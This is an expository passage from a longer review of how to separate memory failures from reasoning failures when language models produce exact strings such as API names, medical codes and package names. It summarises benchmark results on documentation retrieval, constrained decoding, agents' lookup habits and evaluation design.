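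*Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (2025) describes a similar pattern with clinical notes. Reasoning models were clearly better at finding the broad category of a diagnosis, but only modestly better at the most detailed level. The study focused on just ten codes, and some of the reasoning models' advantage probably came from understanding the notes better.

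We would expect this if thinking helps mainly through related facts. Facts about a tumour can lead to the right category, because the category reflects where the tumour is and how it behaves, but they help less with the remaining characters of the code. Related facts may not help at all with a phenotype code, since nothing about tremor suggests the number 1337.

Thinking might still help with an arbitrary string in other ways. Filler text helped regardless of its content, so extra computation could help with a code as well as with a name. A model could also use its thinking to recreate the kind of text where it learned the string. If asked which field holds a new calendar's title, it could write out the start of Google's Python sample and continue with "summary". That would make a hard test of recall more like a test of encoding. It would work only if the model had stored the sample well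 enough to reproduce it, and a model that hadn't could just as easily write a convincing sample with "title" in it.

Lenz and colleagues tested three models from one family on codes that are only partly arbitrary, so their experiment doesn't settle the matter. Nobody appears to have repeated the filler-text and fact-list experiments on phenotype codes or field names, so it is unclear whether either kind of help extends to exact strings.

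## What changes when the model is given the documentation

A model can't reason its way to a string it never stored, but with the documentation in the prompt, it only has to find the string and copy it. Correct documentation removes most errors in rare names, and many coding tools now fetch documentation automatically. Exact recall still matters, though, because a search system may supply the wrong page, and a model that can search for itself may not do so when it needs to.

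### Rare and common cloud functions

How much documentation helps depends heavily on what the model already remembers. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measures this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. Each task requires one function from the libraries for Amazon Web Services or Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The prompt contains the necessary imports and variables, plus a comment describing what the function does, and stops just before the call. To estimate how often models have seen each function, the paper counts its appearances in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. It classes functions with up to 10 appearances as rare and those with more than 100 as common.

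The scoring uses a dummy function that accepts the same arguments as the real one. A call is valid if it has the right name, every required argument and no arguments that the function doesn't accept. The values of the arguments don't matter.

From memory, GPT-4o made valid calls to common functions 93.7% of the time and to rare ones 38.6% of the time. For StarCoder2 3B, a small open model, the rates were 84% and 12%.

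The researchers then ran the model twice to add documentation. In the first run, the model writes a call from memory, and a keyword search uses the name in that call to find documentation for similar functions. The system adds the results to the prompt for the second run. The table shows how StarCoder2 3B did across all the tasks when the search always found the right function.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
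| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 41.8% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.7% |
| Description of the function | 79 | 53.2% |
| Function name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.8% |
| Description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.1% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.8% |

The name alone added 11 points, while the name with the arguments added 45, so the model mostly lacked the argument names. About 50 tokens of exact strings helped almost as much as the full page.

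Real search systems often find the wrong page. To study the effect of this, Jain and colleagues set their search to include the right function only half the time. The last row shows a selective method they proposed as a fix.

| GPT-4o's prompt | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documentation | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| Always one page, right half the time | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
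| The same search, used only when in doubt | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% |

With the right documentation, GPT-4o could therefore do much better on rare functions than 47.9%. The 39-point loss on common functions is more worrying, because GPT-4o could usually call these functions correctly from memory. If it made valid calls 90 to 100% of the time when the page was right, it must have made them only about 10 to 20% of the time when the page was wrong.

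The added text began "Use the following API information as reference", so a model that follows instructions closely may have treated it as a request to use the function on the page. That might explain why GPT-4o lost more than the four open models in the same comparison, which lost 18 to 26 points. With StarCoder2 3B, documentation did harm on common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

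### Looking up only doubtful names

The selective method checks the model's first attempt and fetches documentation if the function's name is missing from an index of all the Amazon and Azure functions, or if the model's confidence in the name is below 0.8. Confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the name. If a model gives "delete" a probability of 0.99 and "_blobs" 0.6, its confidence in "delete_blobs" is 0.6.

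Under this rule, GPT-4o needed documentation for 3% of common functions and 51% of rare ones. Its overall share of valid calls rose from 66.4% to 74.6%, whereas adding a page every time had lowered it to 51.5%.

The index alone can't detect a real name used in the wrong place. With only the index, StarCoder2 3B fully recovered its accuracy on common functions but reached 36% on rare ones, compared with 46% when it always received a page. Confidence was a useful signal in these tests, although Rathnasuriya and Yang found it unreliable for whole programs. Measuring it only on the tokens of the name probably helped. Both checks still miss a wrong function if it exists and the model is confident in it.

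### Web requests with only legal names

In their follow-up to WAPIIBench, Maninger and colleagues tried two ways of using a web service's specification. The first was a search system that added five endpoint descriptions to the prompt, and the right endpoint was among them 95% of the time.

The second was *constrained decoding*. Before the model picks each token, software sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the specification. A model writing a request for a new Google calendar could then continue with "summary" or "timeZone", but not with "title". This requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers couldn't apply it to GPT-4o. The table shows the average share of correct requests for the open models on the original tasks. The averages leave out models whose code never ran, so the rows don't cover exactly the same models.

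| Help given | Full request | Endpoint supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13% | 26% |
| Endpoint descriptions in the prompt | 22% | About the same |
| Constrained decoding | 28% | 57% |

When models wrote the full request, the descriptions reduced the number of nonexistent endpoints by 82%. But models also added optional parameters that the task didn't call for, apparently because the prompt listed them. For example, they often used Asana's "opt_pretty", which makes replies easier for people to read and appears in the description of every Asana endpoint. WAPIIBench counts such a request as wrong even if the extra parameter is harmless, so the scores may understate how useful the descriptions were. On the 28 tasks from GitHub, where models already did much better from memory, the descriptions made almost no difference to accuracy.

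Constrained decoding eliminated invented endpoints and parameters, as it does by design. It also more than doubled accuracy when the endpoint was supplied, although the constraints give the model no information about what any parameter means. In many cases, the right name must have been among the model's more probable choices, ranked below an illegal one. This resembles what Sok and colleagues found when they supplied the first token of an answer. Some of the gain probably arose because the constraints also prevent a model from finishing a request before it has included every required argument.

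With constraints and the endpoint supplied, Code Llama 70B got 72% of requests right, compared with 59% for GPT-4o without them. But the average was 57%, so many requests were still wrong even though all their names were legal. Some of these requests failed because the code didn't run, which happened more often under the constraints. Combining both methods produced the best score for full requests, 67% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, but made some other models worse than with no help. The constraints also slowed generation by about two-thirds to three-quarters, although Maninger and colleagues point to other software that applies constraints with almost no delay.

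### Choosing among retrieved codes

Search can replace recall almost completely when the task is to match a phrase to a code. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tests 33 models on ICPC-2, a classification for family doctors with about 1,300 categories. The researchers used 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases that people had typed into a search engine for these codes. For each phrase, a search system picked the closest matches from 73,563 labelled terms. The model received 10 to 200 of these matches with their codes and had to choose one code or none.

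Of the 33 models, 28 had F1 scores above 0.8, and the best, GPT-4.5-preview, reached 0.874. GPT-4o scored only 0.427 when it had to give the codes from memory.

However, the search system accounts for most of this performance. Always taking its first result scored 0.804, and the best model added only 0.07 to that. GPT-4o improved by at most 0.31 when given the search results, reaching about 0.74, which is still below the score from always taking the first result.

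Once the model could look codes up, it almost stopped inventing them, and its remaining errors were mostly errors of choice. In 49% of the wrong selections, a suitable code was in the list and the model picked another. This choice can be hard. "Chest pain", for example, has separate codes for pain from the heart, the muscles and bones, or the airways, and another for unspecified pain. In 35%, the phrase was too vague for any code, but the model chose one anyway. The other 16% occurred because the search had missed a suitable code.

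### Functions that have changed

Models need documentation most when a name has changed since their training, but then the documentation also contradicts what they remember.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict using 270 changes released after December 2023 in popular Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy. Of these changes, 45 replaced a function with another, 128 modified a function, and 97 added one. The researchers tested 11 models whose training ended before these releases, including GPT-4o mini and open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. Each model had to write a short program that used the new or changed function. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's documentation.

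GPT-5 mini judged whether each program at least tried to follow the change, and the researchers ran those that did. With the description alone, 75% of programs tried to follow the change, and 43% of those ran successfully. Adding documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. The table uses the published counts to show the share of all programs that both followed the change, at least partly, and ran successfully.

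| Type of change | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and reasoning prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modified function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All | 34% | 58% | 67% |

The reasoning prompts told the model to analyse the documentation before writing, and then to check its program for old functions, missing arguments and invented ones. Most of the benefit came from the check. Among programs that tried to follow the change, about 74% ran with these prompts, up from 66%. This gain was smaller than the one from documentation.

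Larger models usually followed the changes more often, but their programs weren't reliably better. With documentation, DeepSeek-Coder's programs for modified functions ran 63% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters, 73% at 6.7 billion and 68% at 33 billion. GPT-4o mini did best overall, but documentation didn't help it with modified functions. It succeeded on 94 of the 128 with the description alone and on 87 with documentation. Perhaps it could already recall these functions well enough that a note about what was different was sufficient.

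Even with documentation and reasoning prompts, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed. Most of them, 781, followed the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 27% of these failures, and in another 16% the model assumed behaviour that the function doesn't have, such as returning a different type of result. About 48% were unrelated to the change.

In one error, GPT-4o mini set an option of SciPy's "cubature" function to "genz-malek" instead of "genz-malik". In another, the model was supposed to use NumPy's new function "unique_values", but it called the older function "unique" and used "unique_values" as a variable name.

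### Whether memory or the document wins

These results are weaker evidence of a conflict with memory than they first appear. Only about 2% of the programs used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one. Another 3% didn't reflect the change at all. Outdated memory may also explain some of the wrong parameters, but Ashik and colleagues didn't test the same models on unchanged functions. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate errors caused by outdated memory from ordinary programming mistakes.

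CloudAPIBench shows the opposite problem. Irrelevant pages often caused GPT-4o to get API calls wrong that it could recall correctly without documentation. Telling models always to trust the documentation might prevent some errors on functions that have changed, but it would probably make this problem worse. It would be better to tell them to check first that the page covers the right function and version.

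### Agents that search for themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers or their software decided what to put in the prompt. An agent, which is a model that can run commands and read files over many steps, has to decide for itself what to look up. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes an agent for physics software. It writes code from the documentation and consults the documentation again when the software returns an error. It can search by keyword or browse the documentation level by level, which helps when it doesn't know the command's name.

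Agents often work without consulting documentation, though. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code used documentation in 63% of 380 sessions and OpenAI's Codex in 37% of 43 sessions. The sessions weren't a representative sample, so these figures are rough. The study also found no sign that agents checked their results after consulting documentation, which human developers often do.

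*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence. In one experiment, agents had the complete source code and documentation of an established library on disk, but no internet access. They had to write programs that used the library and kept their own code short. With a minimal prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library's files in 24% of attempts, and in another 24% it only listed them or checked the version. The attempts that skipped the files all involved well-known libraries, and 92% of those programs still used the library, from memory.

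Luna's programs passed about 86% of their tests with the minimal prompt and 85% with a prompt that made it read the documentation first. These scores are weak evidence of how well Luna remembered names, because it could run its code and fix errors, and every task was solvable without the library. Reading more made the programs shorter, because Luna found functions that it would otherwise have rewritten itself. With the minimal prompt, it never saw 36% of the library names that experts had used in their solutions, compared with 5% when it had to read first.

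Even when agents searched, they mostly looked for names they already had in mind. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms had the form of a name in code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. In one attempt, Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, was using a text-search library and needed stemming, which reduces words such as "searching" to a common root. It searched for "Stemmer", but looked at only the first 100 lines of output and concluded that the library had no such feature. That attempt scored zero, while all six attempts at higher settings used the library's built-in "en_stem" and scored between 79 and 96 out of 100.

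### What is left for memory to do

The case for relying on lookup is strongest for exact spelling. A short list of arguments uses few tokens and corrected most of StarCoder2 3B's errors, and search almost eliminated invented codes in the primary-care test. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that looking up functions makes a model less dependent on memory and helps most when the model doesn't know which function to use. An agent can also run its program and correct a name that the software rejects.

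But an agent that confidently writes a wrong name has no obvious reason to look it up, and running the program doesn't help if the software silently ignores the mistake. Calderon and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters for speed and fluency, and Orlanski and colleagues' results fit that argument. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score of the eight models they tested with established libraries, but it read only 1.4 library files per attempt, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It may have remembered more, but it may also be a better programmer.

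Search doesn't always make up for missing knowledge. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers thought gaps in the agents' knowledge of Lean's standard library were limiting their performance, so they added two search tools. With the tools, the agents used more computation but didn't prove any more than before.

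Lookup changes what a model needs to recall. An agent with a search tool doesn't need to recall the identifier HP:0001337 if it can find it by searching for "tremor". An optional field in a web request is harder to look up, because the model first needs some indication that the field might exist.

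## How to test whether an error came from memory or from reasoning

Comparing a model's answers with and without the documentation is also the simplest way to find out why it went wrong. If a model calls the calendar field "title" without documentation but "summary" with Google's field list, it probably lacked the name. Other tests can narrow down the cause further, but each changes something besides the model's access to the fact, which evaluators have to account for.

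### The same task with and without the document

Asking a model the same question closed-book and then open-book identifies the errors that disappear when the prompt contains the right string. *FinEval-KR* (2025) describes a version of this test with finance problems. Removing key knowledge from the prompt step by step lowered GPT-4o's reasoning accuracy by 28%, but even with that knowledge supplied, GPT-4o was wrong about 7.5% of the time. Those remaining errors are the most likely to be reasoning failures.

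A document can also correct an error that didn't come from memory. Google's page supplies the string, but it also explains what "summary" is for. Documents can also make right answers wrong, as irrelevant pages did with GPT-4o's calls to common cloud functions, so an evaluator should count corrections and new errors separately. A rise from 60 right answers to 93 could mean 33 corrections, or 38 corrections and 5 new errors.

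Some errors would also disappear by chance on a second attempt. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on functions that Python libraries added or changed after December 2023. It keeps a task only if the model fails it three times without documentation. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task would still fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the benchmark may include tasks that the model can occasionally solve from memory. Rerunning the failed tasks without documentation would show how many errors disappear without any help.

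Liu and colleagues also check that a stronger model can solve each task with the documentation. Without this check, an open-book error might be due to essential information missing from the documentation rather than a failure of the model.

### Supplying part of the answer

An evaluator can learn more by supplying one piece of the answer at a time. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) does this with calls to the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. At first, the model sees only a program with the call missing. The researchers then add a description of the function that doesn't reveal its name, and then the library version. In the final variant, the model is given the function's name and the library version but must supply the parameters.

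The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, although it didn't contain the name. The models could evidently produce many of these names once they knew what the function had to do, so the original errors may have come from misjudging what the program needed. But the description may also have helped the models recall the names, in which case some of the errors were recall failures. Adding the version made no difference.

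Descriptions helped far less with the newer functions in NovelAPIBench. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did on 1,670 tasks.

| Supplied in the prompt | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

An explanation alone was almost useless, presumably because the model had never learned most of these function names. Supplying the name reduced the share of tasks where the model chose the wrong function from 83.1% to 41.9%. Adding the parameters then reduced errors in the arguments from 19.4% to 6.6%.

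The model still chose the wrong function in 41.9% of tasks when the prompt named the right one. Liu and colleagues include in that figure programs that avoid the intended function and do the job another way, which is not a memory failure. The name and parameters are most of the exact strings that a call needs, yet they were enough for only 43% of tasks. The model often seems to have lacked other knowledge about how to use the function, which the examples supplied.

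### Completion, recognition and repeated attempts

If the model corrects an error when given the document, it may have stored the string but been unable to retrieve it. An evaluator can check this with a completion test like the one in WikiProfile, with the model's thinking turned off.

A correct completion is good evidence that the model has stored the string, if the context doesn't give the answer away. A wrong completion is weaker evidence that the model never learned it, since the model may have learned it from a different page. Still, Calderon and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of cases across their 13 models involved a fact that a model knew without thinking but failed the storage tests for. This figure doesn't measure how often the tests miss facts that a model has stored but can't recall.

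Comparing a model's multiple-choice and free answers can help distinguish recognising a string from producing it, but multiple-choice answers depend heavily on the options. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in science questions with "none of the above", making that the correct choice. Accuracy fell sharply for all six models. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect, so its presence alone doesn't explain the drop. The models may have recognised the right answer without being able to tell that the others were wrong. They may also have been reluctant to choose "none of the above".

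Repeated sampling estimates how much probability a model gives to the right string. It can reveal a name that the model produces only occasionally, but enough attempts will also produce lucky guesses. Suppose that a model picks evenly among 20 plausible field names. Its chance of writing the right one at least once in eight attempts is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Requiring the right answer in more than half of the attempts almost eliminates this kind of luck, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same guess every time. A model that follows a naming convention may write "timeZone" eight times out of eight without having stored it. Bombieri and colleagues repeated identical prompts for codes and found that consistent answers can also be wrong.

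### Specifications that memory can't help with

A more direct way to remove memory is to use names that the model can't have learned. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) does this with two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents, created from the same set of facts. One collection uses real names. In the other, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each collection has 1,200 questions that require combining two or more facts.

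Without the relevant documents in the prompt, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real version and almost zero on the renamed one. With the documents, they did about as well on the renamed version as on the real one, or better. Gu and colleagues suggest that memorized information about the real names sometimes interfered with the models' use of the text.

Failure on the renamed version alone could mean that the model reasons badly or that it lacks background knowledge it normally relies on. Comparing results on the two versions shows how much the real names help.

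In one task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. They did better with real names, even when they could see each page's full contents. An open-book score on a well-known specification may therefore partly reflect memory.

Gu and colleagues suggest renaming whole code libraries in the same way. In the calendar example, an evaluator could change "summary" to "caption" throughout Google's page and in the software that checks the requests. A model that follows the page would write "caption", while one that follows a habit from training might still write "summary". The choice of new name matters because "title" would be easier to guess than "summary", while a random string might be harder to match to its purpose or copy correctly.

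A model should also be able to pass the test when the names in it come from its training data. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes tests of small models on cyclopts, a Python library newer than their training data. The control was Python's standard library, which was certainly in that data. In one test the models failed even the control, apparently because they couldn't follow instructions such as "set only the second parameter". Their cyclopts scores in that test were therefore not evidence of what they could recall.

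### A worked test of 100 field names

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 100 field names from one specification. The model gets 60 right closed-book. With the document in the prompt, it corrects 33 of its 40 errors and still gets the original 60 right. The evaluator then tests the 33 corrected names in their original context, and the model completes 12.

| Result | Names | Most likely explanation |
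| --- | --- | --- |
| Right closed-book | 60 | Remembered or guessed |
| Corrected by the document, and completed in the original context | 12 | Stored but not retrieved |
| Corrected by the document, but not completed in the original context | 21 | Never learned, or stored too weakly to detect |
| Wrong with and without the document | 7 | Misread the document or reasoned badly |

This supports attributing about a third of the 33 corrected errors to retrieval. But the sample is small, and if these names were a random sample from a much larger specification, the true share could plausibly be from about 22% to 53%.

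In the seven remaining errors, the model failed to use the document, so these open-book errors are reasoning failures by the definitions used here. The model may also have lacked those names in memory, which the completion test could check. The evaluator should read the seven answers in case the document was unclear or the answer key was wrong.

Lucky guesses need a separate control because they are hidden among the 60 right answers. The later steps only examine errors, so they would never reveal that the model had guessed "timeZone" from a convention. As with tests of storage, a new specification with similar conventions can provide this control. If the model guesses 20% of its names closed-book, and if the names it doesn't remember in the original test are equally easy to guess, the number it remembers, S, satisfies

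60 = S + 0.2 × (100 − S)

This gives S = 50, so about ten of the 60 right answers were probably guesses. The 12 correct completions need the same control, using only names in the new specification that the model had failed to guess when asked directly.

Another approach is to read the model's reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) lists labels that distinguish between a knowledge gap, a misread question, a logical error and a lucky guess, which is a right answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. This only works if the model writes out its reasoning, and even then the model may have settled on an answer first and written the reasoning to justify it.

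### Errors that the file reveals

Code lets us compare errors that a model can catch by reading with errors that require outside knowledge. An undefined variable is visible in the file itself, whereas spotting a false import usually requires knowing which packages and modules exist.

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes both. It has 1,951 samples based on public code in seven programming languages. Each sample has a correct version and a false one that differs in a single element. That element is an undefined variable in 577 samples, a false import in 478, an invented method (a function that belongs to an object) in 461 and an invented parameter in 435.

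Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the false versions, and four other models judged each version separately. A model gets credit for a sample only if it accepts the correct version and rejects the false one. A model that accepts everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. In the last of three rounds of construction, GPT-5.2-Codex judged 89% of the undefined variables correctly, but only 59% of the false imports.

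Some labels were still wrong at that stage, because a supposedly false import might actually exist. The researchers then ran both versions of each sample and kept it only if the correct version worked and the false one produced the expected type of error. Three experts reviewed the remaining samples, editing 207 and rejecting six. The table shows how often eight models judged the final samples correctly.

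| Judge | Undefined variable | Method | Parameter | Import |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98.1% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.2% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 75.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 94.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 84.2% | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 77.1% | 74.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.1% | 78.2% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.5% | 73.0% | 63.5% | 56.9% |
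| GPT-4o-mini | 58.0% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 48.7% |

GPT-5.2-Codex's score on imports rose from 59% to 75%, probably partly because the wrong labels were gone. The final samples also come only from files that run on their own, about 5% of those collected. Earlier files could import modules from elsewhere in the same project, which the judges could not check.

Every judge did best on undefined variables. In Erfanian and colleagues' figures, imports were the hardest type for all but three models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini did worst on parameters, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did worst on methods. The paper nevertheless describes imports as the hardest type for every model. The exceptions don't much affect the comparison with undefined variables, since methods and parameters usually require knowledge of a library too.

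The gap between undefined variables and imports is about 21 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 15 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Both models could clearly follow the code well enough to spot an undefined variable, so the gap most plausibly comes from missing knowledge of which packages and modules exist.

However, the types may differ in other ways. The false imports may have been more convincing than the false variables. The researchers also favoured samples that had fooled the original judges, one of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. This probably lowered that model's scores, perhaps more for some types than others. A more direct test would give the judges a list of real packages and modules. If missing knowledge is the problem, most of the gap should disappear.

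The same difference appeared when models had to write the missing element themselves. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B produced a working file for 77% of the missing imports, compared with 85 to 91% for the other types of missing element.

### Scoring exact strings

Exact match is the right test for a field name with only one accepted spelling, but it is often too strict for code, where several completions may work. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B matched the original code exactly in 54.1% of Delulu's samples, but 84.5% of its completions ran. Running the code is a looser test that can miss errors, because a program can call the wrong function and still run.

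Comparing an answer with one known error can be even more misleading, because a model can easily invent a different wrong name. Erfanian and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the share of completions that look more like the false version they chose than the correct one. It was only 1% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, even though 15.5% of its completions failed.

When language models grade the answers, agreement between them doesn't show that they are strict enough. In WikiProfile, graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time, but their instructions allow differences in spelling.

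Checking an answer against the specification shows whether a string exists. Cipollone and colleagues use this check to sort wrong function names into real names in the requested version, names from another version, and names that never existed. Most errors were real names from the same library, so this check alone would have missed them.

The specification can also be incomplete. PyTorch has had `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but the official documentation didn't include it until version 2.4 in 2024. Some Python functions also accept parameters that their definitions don't list by name. An evaluator who relied only on the documentation would count correct answers like these as inventions. Cipollone and colleagues therefore installed each version of the libraries and compared what they found with the documentation. They left out the 3.4% of entries where the two conflicted.

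For web requests, WAPIIBench uses a third score, value accuracy among correctly named fields. This prevents a forgotten field name from also counting as a wrong value. But models may then be scored on different fields. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 field names right and fills in 72 of those values correctly, while model B gets 40 names right and fills in 36 of those values correctly. Model B scores 90% to model A's 80%, but perhaps only because it remembered the easiest fields. It would be fairer to compare them on fields that both named correctly, or to supply all the names.

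### When the answer key is wrong

Churilov's study of invented package names shows how much these details can matter. Earlier versions checked names against lists of packages from 2025. In November 2026, Churilov rechecked them against the live registries and made several other corrections, which lowered every model's error rate by 18 to 24%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented names, counting repeats, fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

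| Reason for removing the name | Mentions removed |
| --- | --- |
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that the registry wouldn't accept | 44 |
| Status uncertain | 11 |
| Different spelling of an existing package | 1 |

The live checks therefore account for only part of the fall. Churilov identified the import names using a list of about 1,157 common ones, so less common names may still count as errors.

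For the live checks, Churilov looked up each name in two ways, repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as missing only if all the results agreed. The dates also mattered, because 25 of the names the models had invented later became real packages. Churilov rightly still counted these as errors, but without the dates, the new checks would have counted them as correct.

Churilov removed names that the registries wouldn't accept, since an attacker couldn't register them. In a test of recall, though, such a name could still be an error, unless the software garbled it while extracting it from the answer.

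The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate of the five models per package name, but the lowest per answer. Only 2.2% of its answers contained an invented name, mainly because so many contained no usable code.

### Sorting questions into knowledge and reasoning

Some researchers have tried to separate recall from reasoning by sorting existing benchmark questions by which ability they test. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu et al., 2025) did this for 11 biomedical benchmarks, using a small model trained on expert-labelled questions to classify the rest. This classifier put only 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, got 56.9% of the knowledge questions right and 44.8% of the reasoning questions.

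The labels are uncertain. The classifier matched the original labels on 81% of 100 test questions, and a medical expert matched them on 79%. A rule based only on word count reached 72%, because reasoning questions tend to be longer. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the task is subjective and don't aim for a perfect separation.

One of their reasoning questions describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and has contracted pupils and wheezing. The symptoms suggest pesticide poisoning, and the question asks for the best treatment. A model could get this wrong because it doesn't know the signs of poisoning, doesn't know the treatment, or fails to connect the two, and we can't tell which from the label "reasoning".

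A finer scale helps describe the questions but has the same limit. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), four medical students rated 180 questions on five levels of reasoning. Many questions from the general benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro needed only one fact or one step.

Another approach is to check which wrong answers a model corrects when it reasons for longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, selected 1,260 science questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at a low reasoning setting but right at a high one. In a sample of these questions, human reviewers attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

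However, thinking can also help a model recall facts, so this method may label some recall failures as reasoning failures. In another experiment, the same researchers extracted facts from the thinking of models trained to reason and gave those facts to the original versions of the models. The facts improved the original models' answers even when those models had already learned them. Part of the benefit of reasoning training was evidently better recall of relevant facts.

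Li and colleagues also gave models facts drawn from DeepSeek-R1's thinking. Ordinary models given these facts did at least 10% better than versions trained to reason that didn't receive them. The researchers conclude that recalling the right knowledge is a major bottleneck. That is plausible, but choosing relevant facts is part of solving a problem, so the prompt may also have supplied some of the reasoning.

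There is a strong argument that memory and reasoning can't be cleanly separated, because most questions need both and the balance depends on the model. One model may have memorised that San Francisco uses "America/Los_Angeles", while another has to work it out from a list of zones. Wang and colleagues therefore place 24 benchmarks on a continuum, with labels that indicate only which ability dominates.

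Their measurements inside models don't show a clean boundary either. One measure, the share of internal values close to zero, seemed to put the benchmarks in a clear order, but that order changed considerably when every prompt ended with the same word, "Answer:". The measure also didn't reliably separate knowledge benchmarks from reasoning ones.

A second measure worked better. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from Qwen2.5 7B's internal values before the model answered. Compared with always choosing the most common option, the classifier was 69 points more accurate on one knowledge benchmark and 11 points more accurate on a mathematics one. But the gains were 22 points on another knowledge benchmark and 18 on a logic one, so the ranges for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks nearly overlapped.

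An evaluator can also write pairs of questions that depend on the same fact. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes pairs about countries, capitals and continents, in which one question needs only recall and the other needs several steps. In the calendar example, one question could ask which field holds a new calendar's title, and the other could ask why the server rejects a request that contains only "description" and "timeZone". If a model reliably answers "summary" to the first question but gives the time zone as the cause in the second, it probably failed to apply a fact that it could recall.
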